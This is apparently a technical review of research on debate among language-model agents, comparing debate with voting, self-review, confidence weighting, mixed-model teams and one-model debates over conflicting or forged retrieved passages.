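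The counting model also leaves out the agents' arguments. In the treasure problem, the agent that answered 225 saw one right and one wrong answer, so counting them would have given it no reason to change. It changed its answer because the other solution contained a step it could use. If sound reasoning persuades more often than unsound reasoning, debate should improve the average agent's answers.

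Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, build a model in which the content of a response matters. Each agent considers several interpretations of the task. It updates its belief in an interpretation $\theta$ according to how likely the task $x$ and the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ would be if that interpretation were right:

$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

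A response that makes sense only under the right interpretation can shift belief more than several vague ones. Debate then provably beats a vote among the first answers under certain conditions. The right interpretation must produce the most accurate answers and make the task most likely, and no agent may rule it out from the start. The responses must be independent once the interpretation is fixed, and at least one first response must fit the right interpretation better than any other.

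The last two conditions are hard to meet. No response is good when all the agents misread the question, and copies of one model often share misreadings. After the first round, the agents have also read one another's text, so their responses are no longer independent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared biases can break the independence assumption.

The other responses can outweigh a single good one. Suppose two interpretations start out equally likely. If one response favors the right interpretation by 2 to 1 and six favor the wrong one by 2 to 1, the formula gives odds of 32 to 1 against the right interpretation.

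Both the theorem and the experiments compare debate only with a vote among the first answers. Hu and colleagues used seven copies of a model to judge questions such as which of two answers was better. The copies debated for up to ten rounds, so a debate could use 77 responses, while the vote used seven. Debate scored higher than voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, tied in one and scored lower in six. With debate instead of voting, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 77.8% to 81.8% on one benchmark, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on another. Most of the differences were within the margins of error.

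The agents in these experiments also quickly stopped being independent. At the start, the number of judges with the right answer varied widely from question to question. By the second round, usually either all seven were right or none were. Once a group is unanimous, a vote among its members is no more accurate than any one of them. In the earlier example, if five agents reached full agreement while each kept a 60% chance of being right, the group's accuracy would fall from 68% to 60%. A debate that ends in consensus would therefore have to make the average agent about eight points more accurate to match a vote taken before it began.

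### Giving confident answers more weight

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep the counting model but change what an agent adds for each answer. Every agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and a more confident answer adds more weight. If right answers come with higher confidence on average, the expected belief in the right answer no longer stays level:

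$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] \geq p_{t-1}.$$

Mathematicians call this a submartingale. In the example with weights of 3 and 2, suppose each right answer now adds 0.8 and each wrong answer adds 0.4. Three right answers and two wrong ones change the weights to 5.4 and 2.8, and the chance of being right rises from 60% to 66%. But if the copies are more confident in their wrong answers, so that wrong answers add 0.8 and right ones add 0.4, the chance falls to 54%, which means that asking for confidence helps only if the copies tend to be more confident when they are right.

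Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model both for right answers and for having high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. The model trained during debates, so it could also learn how much to trust the other debaters' confidence.

The trained agents beat a vote among five answers in 15 of 16 comparisons across two small models, with an average gain of 1.6 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 2.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, debate lost to the vote in most comparisons. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model to combine answers without a reward for accurate confidence, it did worse by an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. The confidence signal therefore seems to help beyond the effect of extra training.

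This still isn't a fair test against voting, because five agents over five turns produce 25 responses. A more direct comparison would be with a single round of answers from the trained model, with each vote weighted by its stated confidence. That would use the same information without any exchange between agents, but the paper doesn't test it.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve the answers that a debate starts with. They sampled ten answers and kept five, choosing as many different ones as possible. The share of debates that started with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Even without further training, debates that started this way beat the vote in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

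However, the method can eliminate a correct majority. Suppose seven of the ten samples give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one. The five that remain contain only two right answers, so the debate has to rebuild a clear majority that the original samples already had. The proof that diversity helps assumes that more distinct answers never make success less likely, and this example puts that assumption in doubt. The correlation between the diversity of the first answers and the gain from debate was positive but tiny, at 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

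### Mixing different models

Copies of one model also share its gaps in knowledge. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel of three identical agents that judged whether a document supported a claim. The panel was reliably better than a single agent on two benchmarks and reliably worse on one, with no clear difference on three. The panel and the single agent used different variants of the model, so the scores can't isolate the effect of debate. But Ji's analysis of the panel suggests that discussion can change how readily agents accept a claim without giving them independent evidence.

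Agents based on different models might correct more of one another's mistakes. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, as part of a wider comparison of five debate methods. They used nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and ran the methods on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two Llama 3.1 models. The methods were Du and colleagues' protocol, Liang and colleagues' debate between two opposed agents with a judge, and three that gave the agents different roles: Exchange-of-Thought, ChatEval and AgentVerse.

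Each method ran on all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, usually with six calls to the model per question. No method was significantly better than a single chain of thought in more than 20% of those combinations, and Liang and colleagues' method never was. AgentVerse beat a chain of thought on one set of programming problems with GPT-4o mini, 85.6% to 78.1%, but it also ran the programs and used the results, an outside signal that the other methods didn't have.

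Mixing two models gave better results than the average of the two used separately. Each time an agent had to respond, a program picked GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random. The table shows average accuracy over all nine benchmarks.

| Debate method | GPT-4o mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' protocol | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
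| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report gains of 2.7% to 8.2% from mixing two models in a debate, but they measure these against the average of the two single-model debates. Someone who can use both models would normally choose the better one. Compared with debates using only GPT-4o mini, mixing raised the score of Du and colleagues' protocol by 2.4 points and Exchange-of-Thought by 2.3, made almost no difference to ChatEval, and lowered AgentVerse by 1.7. A single chain of thought from GPT-4o mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks, slightly more than the best mixed debate.

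That comparison is unfair to debate in one respect, because the prompts for Du and colleagues' protocol and for ChatEval didn't ask the agents to reason step by step. The multiple-choice format also ended with the start of the answer, which encouraged an immediate reply. When Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to reason first, the accuracy of Du and colleagues' protocol on MMLU rose from 74.7% to 84.1%.

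The remaining gap between debate and voting then disappeared. On the seven benchmarks where a vote is possible, GPT-4o mini averaged 79.0% with one chain of thought, 80.4% with a vote, and 80.5% with a debate in which the agents reasoned step by step. Adding Llama to that debate raised the average to 82.1%. This is the study's best evidence that mixing models can help, because the mixed debate beat the stronger model's vote, not just the average of the two models. It is unclear whether the models needed to debate, since Zhang and colleagues didn't test a vote that combined answers from both.

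A vote among different models would have its own weaknesses, because different models still make many of the same mistakes. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) ran debates among three different models on six benchmarks. When the agents disagreed, the minority had the right answer in about a quarter of cases. Recovering all of those answers would have added ten percentage points to accuracy. A small classifier trained on records of the debates decided when to overturn the majority, with a precision of 81.2%, and improved results on all six benchmarks. When a language model made that decision instead, it recovered more of the minority's right answers but overturned so many correct majorities that overall accuracy fell.

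## How reading other answers turns right answers into wrong ones

Agents that read one another's answers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. But agents also change their answers when they review them alone, so an experiment has to measure how often they switch without seeing other agents' answers.

### Ten copies with and without an exchange

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made this comparison with teams of ten copies of the same small model. They used GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers, and MMLU-Hard, their selection of questions on physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen2.5 answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other combination of model and test used 100 questions. Over three rounds, each agent answered once and then revised its answer twice. A vote among the ten then decided the team's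 answer.

The experiment had three arms, which differed in what an agent read before revising. In the debate arm, the agent read its own previous answer and the other nine agents' answers, each with a confidence score and up to 140 tokens of reasoning. The prompt warned that the other agents might be wrong. In the self-review arm, the agent read only its own previous answer. In the control arm, it read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, which also lengthened the prompt but gave no direct help with the question.

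| Model and test | One answer | Self-review | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

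Debate scored below self-review in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. With Qwen, even unrelated reasoning scored higher than debate, so the longer prompt can't explain why debate scored lower.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways teams of agents lost right answers. Agents adopted the majority's answer (up to 85.5% of the time), they abandoned right answers (up to 70.0%), and the vote rejected right answers that at least one agent had given (up to 32.3% of questions). All three figures need careful interpretation.

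The 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard is, by the appendix's definition, the share of all agents whose answer matches the most common one among their peers, whether or not they changed it. It is therefore not a rate of conversion. Before any exchange, an average of 87.2% of the Qwen agents already agreed on an answer. Agreement then rose to 90.1% in debate and fell to 81.7% in self-review, which is a better sign of conformity. On GSM-Hard, agreement rose from 58.4% to 83.5% with debate, but it also rose to 73.0% when the agents never saw one another's answers.

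The 70.0% is the share of right answers on GSM-Hard that Ministral agents changed to wrong ones in the next round. Only 10.7% of wrong answers became right. Putting these rates into the recursion for self-review gives an eventual accuracy of about 13%, close to the average agent's final accuracy of 14.4%. But much of the damage didn't depend on what other agents wrote about the problem. Ministral's team score was 17.0 points lower with unrelated reasoning than with self-review, and another 10.6 points lower with debate. This model seems to have trouble with any added text. Qwen agents changed right answers to wrong ones on GSM-Hard at almost the same rate in all three arms, between 6.2% and 7.1%.

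The 32.3-point gap also comes from Ministral on GSM-Hard. At least one of its ten agents ended with the right answer on 53.0% of problems, but that answer won the vote on only 20.7%. Such gaps can arise without debate, and on MMLU-Hard they were wider after self-review than after debate for all three models. MMLU-Hard questions have four options, so at least one of ten agents guessing at random would be right 94% of the time.

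Comparing the teams' answers problem by problem gives stronger evidence that debate turned right answers into wrong ones. Over three runs of 100 problems, Ministral's self-review team was right and its debate team was wrong in 100 cases. In 96 of those cases, at least one debater had started with the right answer, and in 56 most of the debaters had. The debate team was right and the self-review team wrong in 17 cases.

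### Better agents, worse teams

In three of the six combinations of model and test, debate made the team worse even though it made the average agent better.

| Model and test | Average agent, self-review | Average agent, debate | Team, self-review | Team, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 54.0% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 32.2% | 36.9% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
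| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 42.4% | 43.8% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

Voting was 5 to 9 points more accurate than the average self-reviewing agent, but only 1 to 3 points more accurate than the average debater. The debaters had come to make the same mistakes, so voting could correct few of them.

Changing how the agents exchanged answers made little difference. When each Qwen agent read two randomly chosen peers instead of nine, debate scored 59.7% on GSM-Hard and 60.7% on MMLU-Hard, still below self-review. Sampling more randomly made the agents' first answers more varied, but by the end they agreed almost as much as before. Their stated confidence couldn't guide them either, because every model gave 100 out of 100 for at least 78% of its first-round scores, and confidence was nearly unrelated to being right. When confidence is this uninformative, weighting answers by it, as Zhu and colleagues proposed,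 can't help without training.

### Limits of the comparison

The self-review arm also ended with a vote among ten copies, so its lead over debate doesn't show that one model reviewing its own answer would do as well as a debating team.

The first answers were also unusually weak. Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from 25.6% for one answer to about 60% in all three arms, a much larger gain than self-review normally produces. The first prompt set a limit of four lines of working, which the revision prompts didn't repeat, so some of the gain in every arm may come from having more room to calculate.

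A single copy of the model, given ten times the output allowance and told to work carefully and check its answer, sometimes did as well as a team. On MMLU-Hard, it scored 66.7% with Qwen, the same as the self-review team, using a tenth of the tokens. With Ministral it scored 70.0%, higher than any team. On GSM-Hard, Llama scored 40.0%, about the same as with debate, but Qwen scored 43.5%, well below its debate score, and Ministral scored 18.7%, lower than its ordinary single answer.

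The length limit on replies could also distort the results. In early tests on MMLU-Hard with a limit of 350 tokens, 82.2% of Ministral's last-round debate replies had no readable answer, mostly because they ran out of space. Debate trailed self-review by 26.3 points, and raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut the difference to 3.3 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna kept the 350-token limit for GSM-Hard, where fewer than 1% of replies lacked an answer. Missing answers therefore don't explain Ministral's collapse there, but a higher limit might have reduced it by giving the model more room for calculations.

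Debate did less harm in a small test with a reasoning model, Qwen3 8B, on 100 questions from each benchmark. On GSM-Hard, a vote among the first answers scored 73.0%, self-review 73.6% and debate 72.0%. On MMLU-Hard, the first vote scored 86.0%, self-review 87.0% and debate 90.0%. The agents changed only 2% to 6% of their answers in a round. In the first exchange on MMLU-Hard, 3.3% of answers went from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. A long chain of thought may make a model less likely to abandon a correct answer, but debate's lead on MMLU-Hard was only three or four questions out of 100, which is weak evidence that it helps such models.

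### When stronger models are in the majority

Teams that mixed two models had erratic results in *The Cost of Consensus* and did not reliably do as well as the stronger model debating with itself. On GSM-Hard, five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0%, far above the score for Llama-only or Ministral-only debates. Five Qwen and five Llama agents scored 33.7%, far below the score for Qwen-only debates.

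*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested mixed teams more systematically, using Du and colleagues' protocol with three agents and two rounds of revision. The models, from strongest to weakest, were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the accuracy of a vote before and after debate, averaged over five samples of 100 questions.

| Team | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
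|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

After debate, a team of two GPT-4o mini agents and one Mistral agent did worse on all three tests, but the drops were within the margins of error. The harm was much clearer for two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, whose accuracy fell by about seven or eight points on each test, to below that of a single Llama. Three Llama agents lost about four points, so debate did harm even without a weaker member, but replacing one Llama with the weaker Mistral roughly doubled the loss.

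Wynn and colleagues tried debate on 30 combinations of team and test. It lowered accuracy in 21 of them, including all ten on CommonSenseQA, but raised it in six of the ten on GSM8K. One possible reason is that a math solution contains steps another agent can check, whereas an argument about everyday knowledge often depends on which option seems most natural.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. They may have been yielding to social pressure, or they could have been following a sensible policy that sometimes fails, since an answer nobody else gives is usually wrong. Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce conformity by telling the agents that they would receive a payoff only for a correct answer, but the agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

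### How many switches other agents cause

The number of answers that change during a debate overstates the agents' influence on each other, because some would have changed anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of change. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy reconsidered its first answer in three separate trials: alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

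The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reviewed them alone. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29% to another copy's answer after seeing the other copies' choices. The table counts each switch under the least information that was enough to cause it.

| Information that produced the switch | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reviewing alone) | 727 | 452 | 744 |
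| The others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In a debate, unlike a poll, agents read each other's reasoning, but the answer switches that required this reasoning did slightly more harm than good. Over all 4,900 questions, a vote scored 77.35% after both self-review and full debate, although debate used 57% more tokens. Debate corrected 107 wrong team answers and made 107 right ones wrong.

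Accuracy depended heavily on how many agents gave the right answer. When Hao and colleagues set the other four agents' answers themselves, accuracy was 14% if one of the four was right, 61% if two were, and 89% if three were.

An agent that switches may also keep a trace of its earlier answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models on statements that required an intermediate fact, or bridge. After an agent switched to the answer of a unanimous majority, its activity could still represent the bridge behind its original answer. The evidence was clearest when that answer was hidden or removed from the prompt, and all four models kept the bridge in those tests. When the answer was visible, Llama kept almost no trace of it. Hiding the answer also raised the rate at which Qwen3.5 4B switched from 8% to 89%. These results suggest that agreement in a debate can overstate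 how many agents the arguments persuaded, although a model's internal representation does not prove what it would answer if asked again.

### Prompts that ask for verification

A useful remedy has to distinguish switches to wrong answers from switches to right ones. Hao and colleagues tried an intervention that discouraged agents from switching, regardless of which answer was right. It prevented both kinds of switch and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

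Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, express this as a balance. Let $V$ be the share of questions on which a vote among the first answers is right, $H$ the share on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and $N$ the share on which no agent is right. If debate solves a fraction $R$ of the questions in $H$ and $I$ of those in $N$, and spoils a fraction $L$ of those in $V$, its gain over the vote is

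$$\text{gain} = H R + N I - V L.$$

In one experiment with four slightly altered copies of Qwen3 4B, the first vote was right on 72.3% of questions, and a minority had the right answer on another 11.7%. Debate gained 5.3 points on the questions where a minority was right and 0.7 on questions no copy had solved, but lost 2.0 by turning right votes wrong, for a net gain of 4.0 points.

Zhao and colleagues found almost no difference in average score when they asked agents to verify one another's answers, which should raise $R$ and lower $L$. They compared two prompts in debates among four agents over five rounds. Under the verification prompt, each agent had to write a note on the most important agreement or disagreement, then verify its answer against the others. Under the ordinary prompt, each agent had to compare the solutions and revise if needed. Averaged over five benchmarks and three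 ways of choosing the agents, the verification prompt scored 78.17% and the ordinary one 78.10%.

The verification prompt made the agents agree sooner. At the start, at least one agent had the right answer on 84.0% of questions. After five rounds, that share had fallen to 79.3% with the verification prompt and 81.6% with the ordinary one. Most of the gain from debate came in the first round, and later rounds mainly eliminated minority answers, including right ones.

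Although the prompt failed, agents do seem to weigh the quality of an argument to some extent. In a separate test, the researchers showed agents either correct or incorrect reasoning of the same length, with all mention of the answer removed. Correct reasoning left both models tested, Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, more favorable to the right answer on both benchmarks. This contradicts the martingale theorem's assumption that agents only count answers. It also suggests that an instruction to verify adds little to these agents' existing ability to weigh arguments.

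Plain debate also did better than voting in this study. Four copies of Qwen3 4B averaged 74.8% after three rounds (16 responses in total), compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. Most of that lead came from one subject with 60 questions, and the comparison doesn't count the tokens the debaters read. With OLMo, debate averaged 60.1% and voting 58.2%, but voting scored higher on both mathematics benchmarks.

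### Choosing whom each copy reads

Another remedy controls which answers reach each agent. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a small controller, DEAR, to do this for three copies of a model without changing the model. After each round, another program measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One part of the controller uses these similarities to decide which other agents' responses each agent will read. A second part sets how random each agent's next response will be. Training rewarded the controller when the group reached the right answer, but during a debate the controller has no information about which answer is right.

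The table shows results for Qwen3 8B. The controller was trained on GSM8K for the mathematics tests and on school science questions for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per GSM-Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of three | 93.0% | 60.5% | 74.0% | 41.3% | 1,700 |
| Vote of 16 | 93.5% | 60.3% | 75.8% | 40.7% | 8,400 |
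| Ordinary debate | 93.5% | 61.5% | 76.3% | 40.7% | 16,300 |
| DEAR | 94.0% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 52.0% | 6,200 |

On GSM8K, the rate at which a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one fell from 43.3% to 12.5%. Yet accuracy was only half a percentage point higher than with ordinary debate, perhaps because such minorities are rare when a model gets more than nine in ten problems right. The gains were large on harder tests, where the method beat a vote over many more answers while using fewer tokens, which is unusual for a debate method.

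These results support the idea that reading wrong answers causes part of the harm. When Wu and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, removing peer selection lowered accuracy most, whether agents then read every peer's answer or none. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, reading two randomly chosen peers instead of nine brought no gain, so any benefit would have to come from which answers an agent reads, not just from reading fewer.

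However, the comparison doesn't establish that conformity is the cause. The controller also adjusts randomness, which could matter a lot in GSM-Hard's long calculations, where one badly sampled digit makes the answer wrong. It was also trained on problems with known answers, while plain debate and voting had no such training. Testing a vote among independent answers with the same trained control over randomness would show how much of the gain depends on the agents reading one another's answers.

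## One model arguing both sides before a verdict

A single model can also be prompted to write a whole debate, without several copies exchanging answers. It argues for and against an answer, or defends several rival answers in turn, and then decides. One prompt in *iMAD* (2025) has the model answer a multiple-choice question, argue against its answer, and confirm a final choice, all in a single call. *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination* (2024) uses a longer sequence, in which the model writes reasons for each preset answer and defends them against a critic before a judge decides.

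Prompting a model to argue both sides makes it write down objections that an ordinary chain of thought might miss. An objection can correct a mistake only if it contains something the first answer left out, which is most likely when the model has sources that disagree.

### A forged date in three phases

*Debate-of-Thoughts* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a one-model debate for systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt. These documents may contradict one another or what the model learned in training.

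One of their test questions asks when the governorship ended in the city whose basilica is named after the apostle crucified upside down. The apostle is Peter, and the city is the Vatican. The model receives two nearly identical passages. The true one says that the last governor, Camillo Serafini, died in 1952 and had no successor. The forged one puts his death in 1978 and changes the date of a law issued by Pope John Paul II from 2000 to 1978.

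In the first phase, the model looks for contradictions and writes one to four hypotheses, each tied to a source. Here its hypotheses are that the post ended in 1952, that it ended in 1978, and that the year is uncertain.

In the second phase, the model argues for and against each hypothesis. The critic's instructions require evidence from another document or from memory and forbid simply denying the other side's case. The model argues against 1978 by recalling that Serafini was born in 1862, so he would have died at 116. It also objects that John Paul II became pope only in October 1978 and couldn't have issued a law that November. This objection is weak because a new pope can issue laws at once.

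In the third phase, the model acts as judge. It scores each hypothesis $i$ from 0 to 1 on support from the documents, logical consistency and reliability of the source, and picks the one with the highest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_i \left(S_i^{\text{evid}} + S_i^{\text{logic}} + S_i^{\text{source}}\right).$$

The answer 1952 wins with an overall score of 0.96, against 0.12 for 1978. If no hypothesis reaches 0.6, the model answers "uncertain".

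The passages alone could hardly have settled the matter, because each gives a consistent date. The birth year came from the model's memory. In another test, both passages named the wrong actor for a role in *Willy Wonka and the Chocolate Factory*, and the model didn't know the right one. It sensibly rejected every hypothesis and answered "uncertain", but arguing could not have produced the missing name.

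### Accuracy and token cost

Li and colleagues compared the method with a chain of thought, a vote among five chains, and several methods designed for conflicting documents. The strongest of these was usually FaithfulRAG, which has the model write out what it learned in training, compare that with the documents, and reason about the differences. The table shows results on questions from MuSiQue and the reading test SQuAD. Each question came with a true passage and a forged one.

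| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | Qwen3 8B, MuSiQue | Qwen3 8B, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 67.6% | 67.8% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Vote of five chains | 66.9% | 71.6% | 60.7% | 73.4% |
| FaithfulRAG | 77.2% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 79.3% |
| Debate-of-Thoughts, prompts only | 80.4% | 82.8% | 72.8% | 81.9% |
| Debate-of-Thoughts, trained model | 83.6% | 87.9% | 75.6% | 85.3% |

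The debate prompts beat the vote by 8.5 to 13.5 points, a much larger lead than debates between copies of a model usually achieve. Voting helps little here because a forged passage can mislead most of the samples in the same way. But FaithfulRAG, which has no opposing roles, achieved at least three-quarters of the debate's gain over a chain of thought. The debate prompts beat it by only 2.4 to 3.2 points, and each figure comes from a single run. On FaithEval, a benchmark in which passages contradict one another, contradict common knowledge or lack the answer, they beat the best competing method by 3.2 to 8.9 points.

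The debate prompts also include instructions to look for contradictions and to rank sources by date and authority. Some of the gain may come from those instructions, which the experiments don't test in a plain chain-of-thought prompt.

Another test gave Qwen only the forged MuSiQue passages. Its accuracy was 21.5% when it answered directly and 32.8% with the trained debate method, almost the same as the 33.1% it scored with no passage. The method kept the model from following the forged passages but couldn't supply facts missing from its memory.

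Removing parts of the trained Qwen system showed that the critic mattered most. Average accuracy across the five sets of questions fell from 82.4% to 71.7% without the debate, and to 69.4% when the model argued for each hypothesis but never against it. In one case, the model without a critic had to say when the price of oil fell to $10 a barrel. It chose the 2000s over the 1980s because the later date looked like an update, although the forged passage referred to a "1999 energy crisis" that never happened.

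On MuSiQue, the debate prompts generated an average of 294 tokens, slightly fewer than the 311 for a chain of thought. These counts cover only output tokens. The debate takes three sequential calls, each prompt includes the documents again, and the later prompts also include the earlier phases.

The trained version generated 133 tokens, compared with 116 for a direct answer. Li and colleagues trained it on full debates that ended in correct answers, but they say it no longer needs to write the debate out. Its higher accuracy is therefore evidence for training on debates rather than for holding them at test time. It was also trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, an advantage the untrained methods lacked.

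### Hiding the passage from one side

In Debate-of-Thoughts, the critic can see all the documents, so a forged passage may influence its objections too. *When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives copies of a model different information. A defender sees the question and a passage, and argues that the passage is reliable. A critic sees only the question and whatever the defender quotes, and defends the answer it remembers. After up to six rounds, a judge decides whether the passage is reasonable.

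The system then picks an answer by a fixed rule. If the judge rates the passage as trustworthy, the system uses the answer based on it. If not, it uses the remembered answer when the model's confidence in it is at least 0.90, and otherwise declines to answer. Confidence is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens or, where these are unavailable, from how often repeated samples give the same answer.

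Zhou and colleagues tested 600 questions, half with a correct passage and half with an altered one. They changed the year of a village census, for example, from 2006 to 1966 or, more obviously, to 2106. The table shows accuracy over both halves. "Self-critique" is one round of self-review, and "judged debate" is a five-round debate in which one side starts from the passage's answer and the other from the remembered answer.

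| Model | Plain prompt | Self-Ask | Self-critique | Judged debate | Debate among three copies | Zhou and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.2% | 54.8% | 54.5% | 53.7% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 64.3% | 57.0% | 70.7% | 70.8% | 74.6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 58.0% | 59.8% | 57.7% | 59.0% | 64.2% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70.9% | 71.2% | 58.8% | 62.0% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
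| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 61.7% |

The new method scored highest with four of the five models. Its largest gain was with Haiku on altered passages, where it scored 49.9%, compared with 29.7% for the debate among three copies. But it rejected some correct passages. Sonnet's accuracy on those was 91.0% with the new method and 98.7% with a plain prompt, and that loss put the method behind ordinary debate overall.

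Self-Ask gave uneven results because the model can take its answer to a sub-question from the altered passage. On such passages, Self-Ask lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 42.3% to 31.7% but raised Llama's from 9.7% to 23.7%.

Many of the new method's percentages on altered passages are possible only if fewer than 60 questions were counted, although each level of alteration had 60. The scores therefore seem to leave out some questions, perhaps those the method declined to answer. Counting them as errors would lower Haiku's 49.9% to about 46.7%, which is still far ahead. A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't test the confidence rule alone. Trusting the model's memory when it is confident, and the passage otherwise, would need no debate and might do nearly as well.

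The results for judged debate are a reason to take that possibility seriously. Longer debates made judges trust the passage more, whether or not it was right. Between one round and five, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.0% on correct passages and fell from 57.3% to 45.3% on altered ones. Judges had the most trouble with small changes. When a passage was off by 20, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 3.3%.

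### Different evidence and shared memory

Tran and Kiela argue that a debate can help a model only if it uses its information imperfectly, as Haiku did here. On the questions with altered passages, Haiku answered 48.0% correctly from memory alone, but only 16.3% with the passage in its prompt. The passage caused it to miss many questions it could answer from memory, so a critic that never saw the passage could recover many of the right answers.

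*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) separates the evidence further by giving each document to its own copy of the model. In its main example, one document contains a fabricated year, 1998. The copy given that document can't justify the date when challenged, and the system discards it.

When a question comes without documents, the model argues both sides from the same memory. Suppose the question is who was US president when Alexander Graham Bell died, and the model wrongly recalls that he died in 1923. The side arguing for Coolidge will cite that year, and the side arguing for Harding probably won't have the correct date to counter it.

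Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, tested a debate of this kind. A model writes arguments for and against a claim, mostly from memory, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 1. A formula then decides. With one argument on each side, let $v$ be the claim's starting score, $s$ the strength of the supporting argument and $a$ the strength of the attacking one. The final score is

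$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v + (1-v)(s-a) & \text{if } s \geq a, \\ v - v(a-s) & \text{if } a > s, \end{cases}$$

and the claim counts as true if the score is above 0.5. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model rated the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. From a neutral starting score of 0.5, these ratings would give 0.575, so the verdict would be "true". If the model rates both arguments equally, the score stays where it started and the debate has no effect.

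On three sets of claims, covering misconceptions, general knowledge and medicine, the method was only about as accurate as direct answers and chains of thought. Its advantage is that users can contest the verdict. A user who thinks an argument is rated too highly can lower the rating and see exactly how the verdict changes, which an ordinary chain of thought doesn't allow.

### Both sides expect to win

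When one model argues both sides and judges, the verdict depends on how well it can assess its own arguments. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured how ten models rated their own chances in debates on six policy motions. Each side gave three speeches and, after each speech, privately bet from 0 to 100 on winning. One side wins each debate, so well-calibrated bets should average 50.

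| Debate | Average bet after the first speech | After the last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1 | 75.2 |
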